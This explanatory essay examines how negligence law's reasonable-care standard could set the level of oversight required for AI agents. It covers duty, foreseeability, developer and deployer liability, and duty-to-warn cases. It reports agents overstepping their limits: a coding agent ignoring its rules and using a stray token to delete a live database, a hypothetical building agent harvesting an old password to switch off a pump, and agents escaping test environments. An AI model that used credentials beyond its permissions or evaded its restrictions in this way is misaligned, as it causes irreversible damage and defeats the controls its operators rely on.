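# How negligence law's standard of reasonable care could define adequate AI oversight

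## What is reasonable care, and who owes it when an AI agent acts?

Negligence is the civil wrong of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. Most claims over car crashes, surgical mistakes and badly kept staircases are negligence claims, and courts have long applied the same rules to people whose job is to supervise others. Companies now hand a lot of work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as running code or sending payments, with little human direction. When an agent harms someone, the injured person will often sue in negligence, because the claim is available in virtually any court and requires no statute about AI.

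Suppose a property company puts an agent in charge of the pumps, heating and alarms in an office block, and tells it to cut the electricity bill. One wet night the agent switches off the pump that keeps the basement dry. By morning water has come through the wall and ruined the stock of the bookshop next door. The bookseller has never dealt with the property company or the software firm that built the agent.

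To win, she must prove several elements, each as more likely than not. The law professor Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, counts "four (or five)", depending on how causation is divided. The defendant must have owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people like her, and must have breached it by failing to take that care. The breach must be a factual cause of the flood, meaning that the flood would not have happened without it. If the pump had been broken anyway, her claim fails. The harm must also fall within the scope of liability, which many courts call proximate cause. This excludes harms too remote or unforeseeable to hold the defendant responsible for. Finally, she must have suffered a kind of harm that courts compensate, as the owner of soaked books plainly has. If the rain had stopped before causing any damage,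 she would have no claim, however reckless the pump's settings were.

In this example, the software firm is the developer, the company that trains an AI model or builds an agent on one. The property company is the deployer, which puts the agent to work. Oversight covers every means of watching, limiting, correcting or stopping an agent, whether by people or software. Here it could include an alert to the night manager, a setting that keeps the agent away from the pump, or a second AI model that checks each action. Researchers use "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep supervision effective as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors, or too numerous to check by hand.

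The property company probably bought the agent so that nobody would have to watch the pumps overnight. Limited supervision is close to being part of the definition of an agent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill discussed below, uses the International AI Safety Report's description of agents as working "with little to no human oversight". Much of the bookseller's argument about breach will therefore be about oversight.

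### The reasonable person

To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. The test is objective, so the property company's good intentions do not excuse it. Choi gives the example of driving, where a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver are held to the same standard. Likewise, a hobbyist who releases an AI model must know what a reasonably prudent modeller would know, and ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. Following common practice is not enough if that practice is careless.

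Expertise still matters because it changes whom a defendant is compared with. Choi suggests that a court might expect an AI modeller to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but compare someone who cleans training data with a high school or college graduate. The developer of the pump agent would therefore be held to the standard of other careful developers, who know a great deal about how agents go wrong, and the property company to that of other careful businesses that use agents. Actual knowledge raises the standard further. If the developer's own tests had shown the agent shutting down safety equipment, the developer could not defend itself by pointing to a rival that had never run those tests.

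Reasonable care also has an upper limit. In Choi's account, the reasonable modeller need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially where it has not become established in practice. Much of scalable oversight is still research, so a developer is not careless merely because it left out a method from a recent paper. That would be harder to argue if the developer's own staff wrote the paper and found that the method worked.

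In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careful enough, while in England a judge does. A legislature can also set a specific safety rule in advance, and breaking it can amount to proof of carelessness. AI has no single federal benchmark of this kind. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects American courts to assemble one from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and after-the-fact judgments about what precautions were possible. She also warns companies that claimants may cite an ambitious public promise about AI safety as the standard the company set for itself.

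Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, objects that negligence trials come too late and leave the decision to the wrong people. Jurors with no technical training may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed greatly. The objection has some force, but it also applies to negligence trials about surgery or bridge design. Courts handle those by hearing experts, who agree with each other more than AI experts do. Choi concedes that the reasonableness test works poorly where a field is deeply split, and that attempts to define "reasonable" software development have failed for this reason.

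### Who owes the duty

American courts now take a broad view of the duty of care and expect everyone to avoid exposing others to unreasonable risks. Choi notes that in most negligence cases nobody contests the duty. California's Civil Code includes this rule, making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The rule is enough to establish that the property company owed the bookseller a duty, because the company connected an agent to a pump that protected her wall as well as its own basement.

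The developer also acted, by designing and selling an agent that could turn off safety equipment without asking anyone. But it is further removed from the harm, so it can argue that it owed the victims no duty. Choi thinks some courts might accept this argument for remote victims whom nobody could have identified when the product came out, particularly where the service was free to the public. Other courts would treat the victims' remoteness as a question of scope of liability, which leaves more of the decision to the jury.

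By contrast, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent harm done by others unless they have a special relationship with the source of danger, as a jailer does with a prisoner, or have actively made the danger worse. This rule need not cover AI agents, because an agent is not a person in law. Switching one on and leaving it to run is the property company's own conduct, so the ordinary duty of care applies. If a court did treat the agent as a separate actor, a company able to instruct it, restrict it and shut it down would look very much like a custodian.

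The rule about other people's wrongs matters when a person misuses an agent. Suppose a vandal had typed the instruction that stopped the pump. Choi observes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as reasonably foreseeable, so the company that left the agent open to attack would not necessarily escape liability. Suppliers are less exposed under English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the point in a draft summarised by the law firm HSF Kramer. It concluded that a company upstream in the supply chain will very rarely be liable for a third party's deliberate misuse, and that merely knowing a general-purpose system could be misused does not make its supplier liable. An exception might exist for a company that creates a source of danger by building, without suitable safeguards, a model it knows to be capable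 of certain harms.

Negligent entrustment makes people liable for handing a dangerous thing to someone they knew, or had good reason to know, was unfit to have it. The textbook example is lending a car to a drunk friend. A developer would be in much the same position if it sold a hacking agent to a customer who had talked openly about breaking into other companies' networks. The doctrine fits less neatly where a deployer gives a bank password to an agent it has already seen misuse a smaller account, because the rule concerns unfit people and an agent is a thing. A claimant would do better to plead ordinary carelessness in granting the access, and would lose little by doing so.

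In 2024, Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, argued for a standard close to negligent entrustment. He was dissenting in the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. As the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes the dissent in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the provider of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is responsible only when it knows or has reason to know that the recipient will break the law with the product. A developer's lawyer would quote the dissent, but courts hearing negligence claims need not follow it, because Ferguson was interpreting a consumer-protection statute.

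### Dividing the duty between developer and deployer

Both companies can owe the bookseller a duty at once, and the practical question is which of them controlled what went wrong. Brinsa offers a workable division. The developer writes the agent's standing instructions, sets its default behaviour and determines whether it asks for confirmation. The deployer supplies the credentials, chooses which systems the agent can reach and limits its transactions. A user's request may seem harmless and still lead to damage because of choices the two companies made earlier. In the flooded bookshop, the developer's carelessness would be building an agent that shuts down equipment without confirmation, and the deployer's would be connecting it to the pump with an instruction to save power and nobody on hand to receive an alarm.

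Real incidents involve more companies than that. In late April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. By Brinsa's account, the agent hit a problem with a credential, found an access token for the firm's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. The whole episode took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules but had also left the token where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform did not require a second step before deletion. A claimant could blame the model's maker, the agent's maker, the cloud provider and PocketOS itself, and each of them could blame the other three.

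American procedure suits a claimant in that position. Och explains that a claimant can sue broadly and use discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents before trial, to find out who had the authority and who controlled the risk. The claimant can allege that developers had duties to test for the particular use, warn of known limitations and build in safeguards, and that deployers had duties to choose a suitable tool and avoid relying on it blindly. Och also lists a duty to "ensure meaningful human oversight". If more than one defendant was careless, comparative fault lets the court divide responsibility among them.

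Under the UK Taskforce's draft, a court should consider the AI system and also whether the deployer being sued took reasonable steps in selecting the model and in deciding to use AI at all. How far up the supply chain the duty extends will depend heavily on the facts. Choi thinks developers have a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable if a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

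Developers and deployers can agree by contract who will bear a loss. The Taskforce expects such agreements to govern most commercial disputes, which would leave negligence cases fairly rare. The agreements do not bind the bookseller, who signed nothing, but they may still determine who ultimately pays her. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and less insight into the risks. In the United States, legal experts cited in Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) say it remains uncertain whether blame for a rogue agent falls on the company that built the model or the business that used it.

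### When the loss is only money

A café across the road stays dry, but the flood closes the street and the owner loses a week's takings. She will probably recover nothing, even though the same carelessness caused her loss. The bookseller can claim for lost trade as well as ruined books, because her lost trade resulted from physical damage. Lawyers call the café owner's loss pure economic loss, and American courts often dismiss negligence claims for it.

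Choi gives the usual reasons for the rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence. These losses spread widely and are hard to measure, so a duty to avoid them could have no natural limit, and people who care about them can protect themselves by contract. A minority of courts allow recovery where they can confine it to an identifiable group. Malpractice claims against professionals fall outside the rule, and data-breach cases have become an exception. In England, the claimant needs a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards her, such as that between a professional and a client who relies on the professional's advice.

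The limit matters more for AI agents than it did for most earlier technologies because so many agents handle payments, messages and files rather than physical objects. If an agent running a company's accounts causes a cash crisis at a stranger's business, the stranger may have to overcome this limit before any court considers whether the oversight was adequate. The PocketOS deletion is a borderline case because it is debatable whether erased data counts as damaged property.

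### "The AI did it on its own"

The best-known attempt to blame the software came in a case over a small sum of money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight to the funeral. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy actually required customers to apply before travel, and the airline refused to pay.

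Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, and won in February 2024. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The barrier to recovering financial loss did not block the claim because it was for negligent misrepresentation, which the law firm Lerners breaks into five parts: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss.

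Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Low (2024) reproduces the relevant passage for other lawyers in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Rivers answered that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

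Moffatt is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it at the time as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case also involved a chatbot that only answered questions, whereas an agent acts. A more senior court has since reached a similar result, though not under negligence law. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims about two publishers in its AI-written search summaries. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, the judges treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements" and gave no weight to Google's point that users could check the sources.

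The better reason the defence is weak comes from the ordinary law of causation. An independent event, such as a stranger's crime or a freak storm, sometimes breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Choi finds it much less persuasive to treat an AI model's behaviour as such an event. Even if the model was so unpredictable that nobody could have foreseen the specific harm, the developer released a volatile system without proper controls, and the precise manner of injury does not matter so long as harm of that general kind was foreseeable. A company that argues its agent was wildly unpredictable therefore comes close to admitting that it should have watched the agent more closely.

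California has codified part of this in AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute changed the law less than it appears to. In *AB 316* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with this argument, and stressed that claimants would still have to establish every element of their case. Industry groups worried that judges might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how the AI behaved, including on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted text, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly preserves evidence on all three.

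Courts must therefore distinguish between two similar defenses. The property company may not argue that the agent stopped the pump by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen an agent doing so. The first defense, if it succeeded, would end the case without any examination of what the company did, while the second leads the court to examine what the company knew, tested and monitored.

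Ferguson took up the same theme at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments. He objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He also said that in cases where companies had described systems slipping out of human control, the audit trails showed that the systems had done what people told them to do. Within days, the press reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

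The remarks indicate how one regulator will approach enforcement, but they do not bind any court. Ferguson's factual claim is also too broad, since the PocketOS agent broke its written rules. But the agent used only the access that people had left within its reach, and that is enough for a negligence inquiry to return to human choices. Criminal law differs. The main American hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told reporters that an agent might do something that the law would punish if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Negligence does not require intent, so it can apply to some of the conduct that the hacking statute misses, provided that the victim has suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers.

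### What legal bodies and courts have settled

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the common law carry great weight in American courts. Its council approved a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. The institute usually restates what judges have already decided, but the project's co-leader, Mark Geistfeld, explained at the launch that there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw" to restate. The institute therefore chose to write a set of principles drawn from existing tort doctrine. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* gives the scope as bodily injury and property damage, which includes the bookseller's case but not the café owner's or Moffatt's. In December 2026 the institute still listed the project as current and limited access to its working documents to members,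 so courts and companies had no finished text to rely on.

The British have made more progress with a less ambitious document, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms. The Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement is non-binding guidance on the law of England and Wales (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Its central position is that existing contract and tort law can resolve most disputes. As a result, a business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot supplied it, and developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

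Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the Taskforce's final position as largely unchanged from its draft. In the draft, the Taskforce reasoned that AI is in most cases a tool in the hands of whoever exercises relevant control over it. Courts would be slow to find that an AI system's own learning had broken the chain of causation, and the answer might depend on how autonomous the system was and how closely people supervised it. A professional who exercises no oversight of an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. The Taskforce accepted that checking these outputs can be very difficult. A court might respond by limiting how much monitoring it considers reasonable, or it might decide that the professional should not have used a system nobody could monitor properly. Which response judges prefer matters a great deal to companies that sell or run agents too fast or too capable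 for people to check.

4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) noted in July that few cases had reached the courts. In the US case Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother alleged that her son's dependence on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. The court let her negligence claim proceed because the developers allegedly knew of the product's dangers and released it to the public anyway. That ruling means only that the claim could succeed if proved. It concerned the release of a product, and neither it nor Moffatt settled how much a careful company must supervise an agent already at work. Writing in April 2026, Och treated even the existence of a duty to provide human oversight as an open question for the courts.

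## What harms from AI agents must a careful company foresee?

The property company can still argue that its agent stopping the pump was not foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the company's position would not have recognised the risk beforehand. American courts may consider foreseeability at three points in one case, and a company can lose at one and win at another.

A stranger version of the flood shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose the property company had told the agent to leave the pump alone and had given it no login for the pump's controls. At two in the morning, still short of its electricity target, the agent searched an old maintenance mailbox, found a contractor's password, and used it to put the pump into an inspection mode that stops the motor for six hours. It rained while the pump was off, causing the flood.

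### Duty, breach and scope of liability

A judge decides whether the company owed the bookseller a duty of care. The argument over foreseeability at this stage goes back to Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad, a 1928 New York case. A guard helping a man onto a train knocked a parcel from the man's arms. The parcel held fireworks, which exploded, and the blast led to an injury to Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have predicted that dropping the parcel would endanger someone standing where she was. William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to the world at large and that a jury should decide later whether the harm was too remote.

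The American Law Institute sided with Andrews in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care, and a judge can deny that duty only for reasons of policy or principle, not because the particular accident was unforeseeable. According to legal scholar Cecil Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Arizona and Wisconsin have likewise removed foreseeability from the duty stage, because judges often misused the question and because it depends so heavily on the facts that a jury should decide it. Kentucky moved in the same direction in 2013, mainly because its trial judges had been dismissing too many claims without a trial.

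Most states have stayed closer to Cardozo's approach. Abungu draws on a survey of every American jurisdiction by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that courts often call foreseeability the most important factor in deciding whether a duty exists. In New York, judges look closely at the facts of each case before recognising a duty. The bookseller could therefore lose there before any jury heard about the mailbox, while an Arizona judge would leave the question of the mailbox to the jury.

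At the breach stage, the jury considers how likely harm was, how bad it might be and what precautions were available. Most courts do not require the defendant to have been able to foresee the exact injury. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They will owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. On this approach, the property company was careless because it left a working password where an agent could find it, and it would have been just as careless if the night had been dry. Jurors must also judge the company by what it knew or should have known at the time, which is hard to do once they have seen photographs of the ruined books.

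Foreseeability comes up again under scope of liability (also called proximate cause). The jury compares the harm that happened with the risk that made the conduct careless. Someone who hands a loaded pistol to a child is careless because the child may shoot somebody. If the child instead drops the pistol and breaks a playmate's toe, that injury falls outside the risk, even though the carelessness caused it.

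English law took a similar path through two cases about a single fire. In 1951 furnace oil leaked from a ship called the Wagon Mound into Sydney Harbour, drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and caught fire. The wharf's owners sued the ship's charterers, but on the evidence in that case nobody could reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, the court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected the claim in 1961 because the charterers could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but not that it would burn it down. The owners of two other ships damaged in the fire brought their own case and won in 1966 because they had different evidence, which showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small chance of fire. A reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of a disaster without a good reason, and stopping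 the leak would have cost the charterers nothing.

### How generally to describe the accident

The bookseller's lawyer will describe the flood as the result of an agent exceeding its permissions and switching off safety equipment. On that description, the flood was easily foreseeable, because exceeding permissions is one of the first things anyone worries about when connecting an agent to a building.

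The company's lawyer will instead say that an agent with no access to the pump searched a disused mailbox, recovered someone else's password, and chose a mode meant for the annual inspection a few hours before unusually heavy rain. Nobody would have predicted that sequence, and the bookseller would lose if the law required that kind of prediction. Both descriptions of the night are true, but a judge or juror who accepts one of them has largely decided whether the harm was foreseeable.

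There is no formula for choosing between them. Abungu cites the policy researcher Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who find it unclear how courts will decide whether a victim's injuries were foreseeable in AI cases. Two judges could therefore reach opposite results on the same facts. Older cases suggest that an unusual chain of events is a weaker defence than it sounds. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular line until it injured a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi struck a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The courts treated both injuries as foreseeable. In the British case of Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, a boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were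 foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

But the bookseller's description is too broad. "The agent exceeds its permissions" doesn't mention any harm, and it covers an agent that reads the wrong calendar as well as one that floods a shop. If that description were enough, almost anything an agent did wrong would count as foreseeable.

A better description can come from the precaution that the company left out. A careful company would have cancelled the contractor's old password because a person or a piece of software might use it to tamper with the pump and let water in, which is what happened. On this approach, the company did not need to predict details such as the mailbox and the inspection mode. The approach also excludes some harms. Suppose the contractor saw an alert about a login he had not made, drove over in a hurry and knocked down a cyclist. The old password helped to cause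 the cyclist's injury, but companies don't cancel old passwords to prevent traffic collisions.

### Is unpredictability an excuse?

The narrow description helps developers. Even the people who train modern AI models struggle to explain what the models do, so a developer may be telling the truth when it says that nobody could have predicted the agent's route to the password. Some scholars conclude that negligence law will be hard to apply in such cases. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee, for example, asked how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee behaviour that the system's own builders could not.

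Abungu answers that developers chose to build systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. The argument starts from abstraction, the ordinary engineering practice of specifying a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignoring everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans were grown. AI developers draw similar boundaries. They choose enormous neural networks over simple decision trees because the networks are more accurate, even though their reasoning cannot be followed. When developers use reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model learn how to obtain it, so they cannot say in advance how it will handle every situation. On this argument, a company that has profited from trading predictability for performance should not be able to use the unpredictability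 as a defence.

Abungu partly accepts that opacity is a property of very large models, whatever developers choose, but thinks that building such models despite known risks is still a choice. Developers also spend a great deal on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. To Abungu this looks like an attempt to fix a problem afterwards, in companies that put performance first. Courts can also find a common practice careless, so it is not enough that the whole industry builds models the same way.

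The engineering half of Abungu's argument is weaker than the legal half. No decision tree could run an office block from instructions in plain English, so the developer of the pump agent could not really have chosen a transparent version. It did choose to sell an agent it could not fully predict, to let it search mailboxes, and to release it with a certain level of monitoring. Those choices are enough to support Abungu's conclusion, and a claimant would do better to focus on them than on neural network design.

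Abungu's proposal is narrower than the argument might seem to justify, covering only the duty stage of personal injury claims against developers. At that stage, judges would treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's agent. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In states that already presume a duty, a developer could defeat the presumption only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.

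Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations. It wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state where courts examine the facts closely at the duty stage, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under the proposal, the case would go ahead, but the developer could still argue to the jury that it had designed and tested the agent carefully, or that the death was not a foreseeable result of anything it did.

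Misuse, malfunction and misalignment cover nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so the proposal would have much the same effect as adopting the Restatement for this one class of cases. That makes it less radical than it looks. It would not help the bookseller, who lost property, but it would help a caretaker who got an electric shock in the flooded basement.

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, reaches a related view through economics. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he argues that AI's unpredictability calls for adjusting tort law rather than creating a new system, because ordinary products also fail in ways their makers never imagined. According to Abungu's summary, Herbosch would allow a negligence claim if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil would have courts ask whether the defendant should have anticipated the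 general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil's proposal concerns proximate cause, so it would help claimants who have already reached the jury, whereas Abungu is trying to help them reach it.

The usual objection to all three is that liability would have no end. This objection is not very strong against Abungu's version, because duty is only one element of the claim and the developer keeps its other defences, although it would have to pay for more litigation before it could use them. The objection has more force against Weil's version, because scope of liability is the last stage at which a court can call a harm too remote. If the category of harm at that stage were simply "harm from a misaligned agent", the court could exclude very little. The category has to be narrow but still include the kind of harm that made the precaution worth taking.

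Another objection is that making people pay for harms they could not foresee is unlikely to make them more careful, since nobody can guard against an unknown danger, as the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating point out. Abungu partly accepts this, but replies that a broad duty may still push developers towards general precautions, such as more transparent models, and that compensating injured people matters too. Herbosch gives a different reason to limit liability, which is that developers do not capture all the benefits of useful systems, so they might build too few if they had to pay for all the harms.

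### What the company should have known

Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known. The law treats a defendant with constructive knowledge as if it actually knew. The phrase "knew or should have known", common in complaints, covers both. The charterers of the Wagon Mound lost the second case on constructive knowledge, because a competent engineer would have realised the oil might burn.

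Published incidents are one way a surprising harm becomes something a company should have known about. After the agent at PocketOS used a stray access token to delete a live database in April 2026, a developer could hardly claim that no one had imagined an agent using a stray credential. The bookseller would have had a harder case if the same flood had happened in 2023. But much of the general risk was described in print fairly early. Abungu notes that in 2024 a United Nations advisory board was already calling for governance against potential "loss of human control over autonomous agents".

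The incidents of summer 2026 have probably expanded again what a careful company must foresee. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, about agents whose best-known incident was in July, predicted that companies using advanced agents would face a wider expectation of reasonable protective measures as people come to see cyber incidents by agents as foreseeable. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* goes further, warning that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, and advises companies to document their risk controls. The breach stage is supposed to exclude such hindsight, but defendants still have to plan for jurors who are likely to use it.

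A firm that builds agents ought to follow reports of agents going wrong, while a landlord with three office blocks may never have heard of PocketOS. This difference fits Herbosch's view that deployers should take more care as developers tell them more about an agent and its limits. His approach also gives developers a reason to share that information. If the pump agent came with a clear warning that it sometimes looked for passwords, the property company would find it very hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this behavior.

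A company's own test results are stronger evidence than press reports because they concern the product that caused the harm. Suppose the developer had run the agent through a thousand simulated nights, and in four of them it had used a login that nobody had given it. The developer would then have known about the failure and roughly how often it occurred, so the parties would argue about what the developer did in response. Many AI developers also publish safety reports describing their tests when they release a model, and a claimant can quote any failure described there as proof that the developer knew about it.

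A company that looks for risks and records what it finds creates the claimant's best evidence, which gives it a reason not to look. The law partly offsets this through constructive knowledge, which treats a company as knowing what it should have known. If careful developers test whether agents misuse passwords, a developer that skipped the test should have known the result. But the claimant must then prove what the test would have shown, which is harder than citing an existing report. A long list of known risks also does not by itself make a company careless. The Privy Council accepted that a reasonable person may disregard a small risk for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it.

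### When a company has its own warnings

Knowledge of a danger is clearest when someone warned of that particular harm before it happened. The leading American case is the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapists that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who detained him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the potential victim. "Should determine" is another example of constructive knowledge. The law professor Anat Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that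 permit therapists to disclose threats, and four that recognise neither.

Claimants are now making a similar argument against AI companies. According to one complaint, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after she had killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The province's government, which is suing alongside victims and their families, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

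OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. It argues that it had no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures may help OpenAI argue that it did not breach a duty of care, but they also show how much material its systems had classified as worth refusing. OpenAI also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

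Another case looks more like Tarasoff because the victim was identifiable and had complained to the company herself. A woman suing under the name Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce false clinical reports about her. She says OpenAI called her notice of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), lists negligent entrustment first. In a suit against Google, a father alleges that the company's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son took his own life, and that no one restricted the account. Lior thinks so many flags could support a duty to protect.

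The rulings of 2026 in these cases have left the main question open:

| Case | What the judge decided in 2026 | Did it settle the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe's suit | In April, the user's account must stay blocked and OpenAI must hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*) | No, a temporary measure |
| Suit over a man who killed his mother and himself | In April, the federal case may proceed alongside a similar one in state court (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)) | No |
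| Tumbler Ridge suits | In December, OpenAI may not keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed | No, the motion to dismiss was still pending |

Whether to extend Tarasoff is a harder question than it seems from these cases. Lior favours a narrow duty, triggered when automated systems flag a conversation as dangerous, and argues that it would be easier to justify than the therapist's duty because chatbot users have weaker claims to confidentiality. But even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, many people write about violence they will never commit, and there is often no named victim to warn. A broad duty could also lead AI companies to inform on millions of people, or to stop monitoring so that they would have nothing to report. Lior expects courts to reject that tactic as wilful blindness.

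Most of these difficulties disappear when the warning is about an agent and not a user. Running an agent is the company's own conduct, so the claimant does not need a special relationship like the one in Tarasoff. The company can usually act on an alert by pausing the agent, which breaks no confidence and restricts nobody's liberty. Securities regulators have long taken a similar view of supervisors who ignore red flags. If a monitor (software that checks an agent's actions and raises alerts) had reported 38 attempts by the pump agent to use other people's passwords, the property company would have almost no argument left that the harm was unforeseeable. It might still argue that it had not breached its duty of care if the same monitor had also raised 10,000 false alarms that month.

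## How much oversight is enough, and does a human reviewer supply it?

False alarms cost money because somebody has to investigate each one. Negligence law expects a company to take only those precautions, including oversight, that prevent more harm than they cost. American lawyers usually express this as the Hand formula, named after Learned Hand, the judge who set it out in a case about a sunken barge.

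### A barge with nobody aboard

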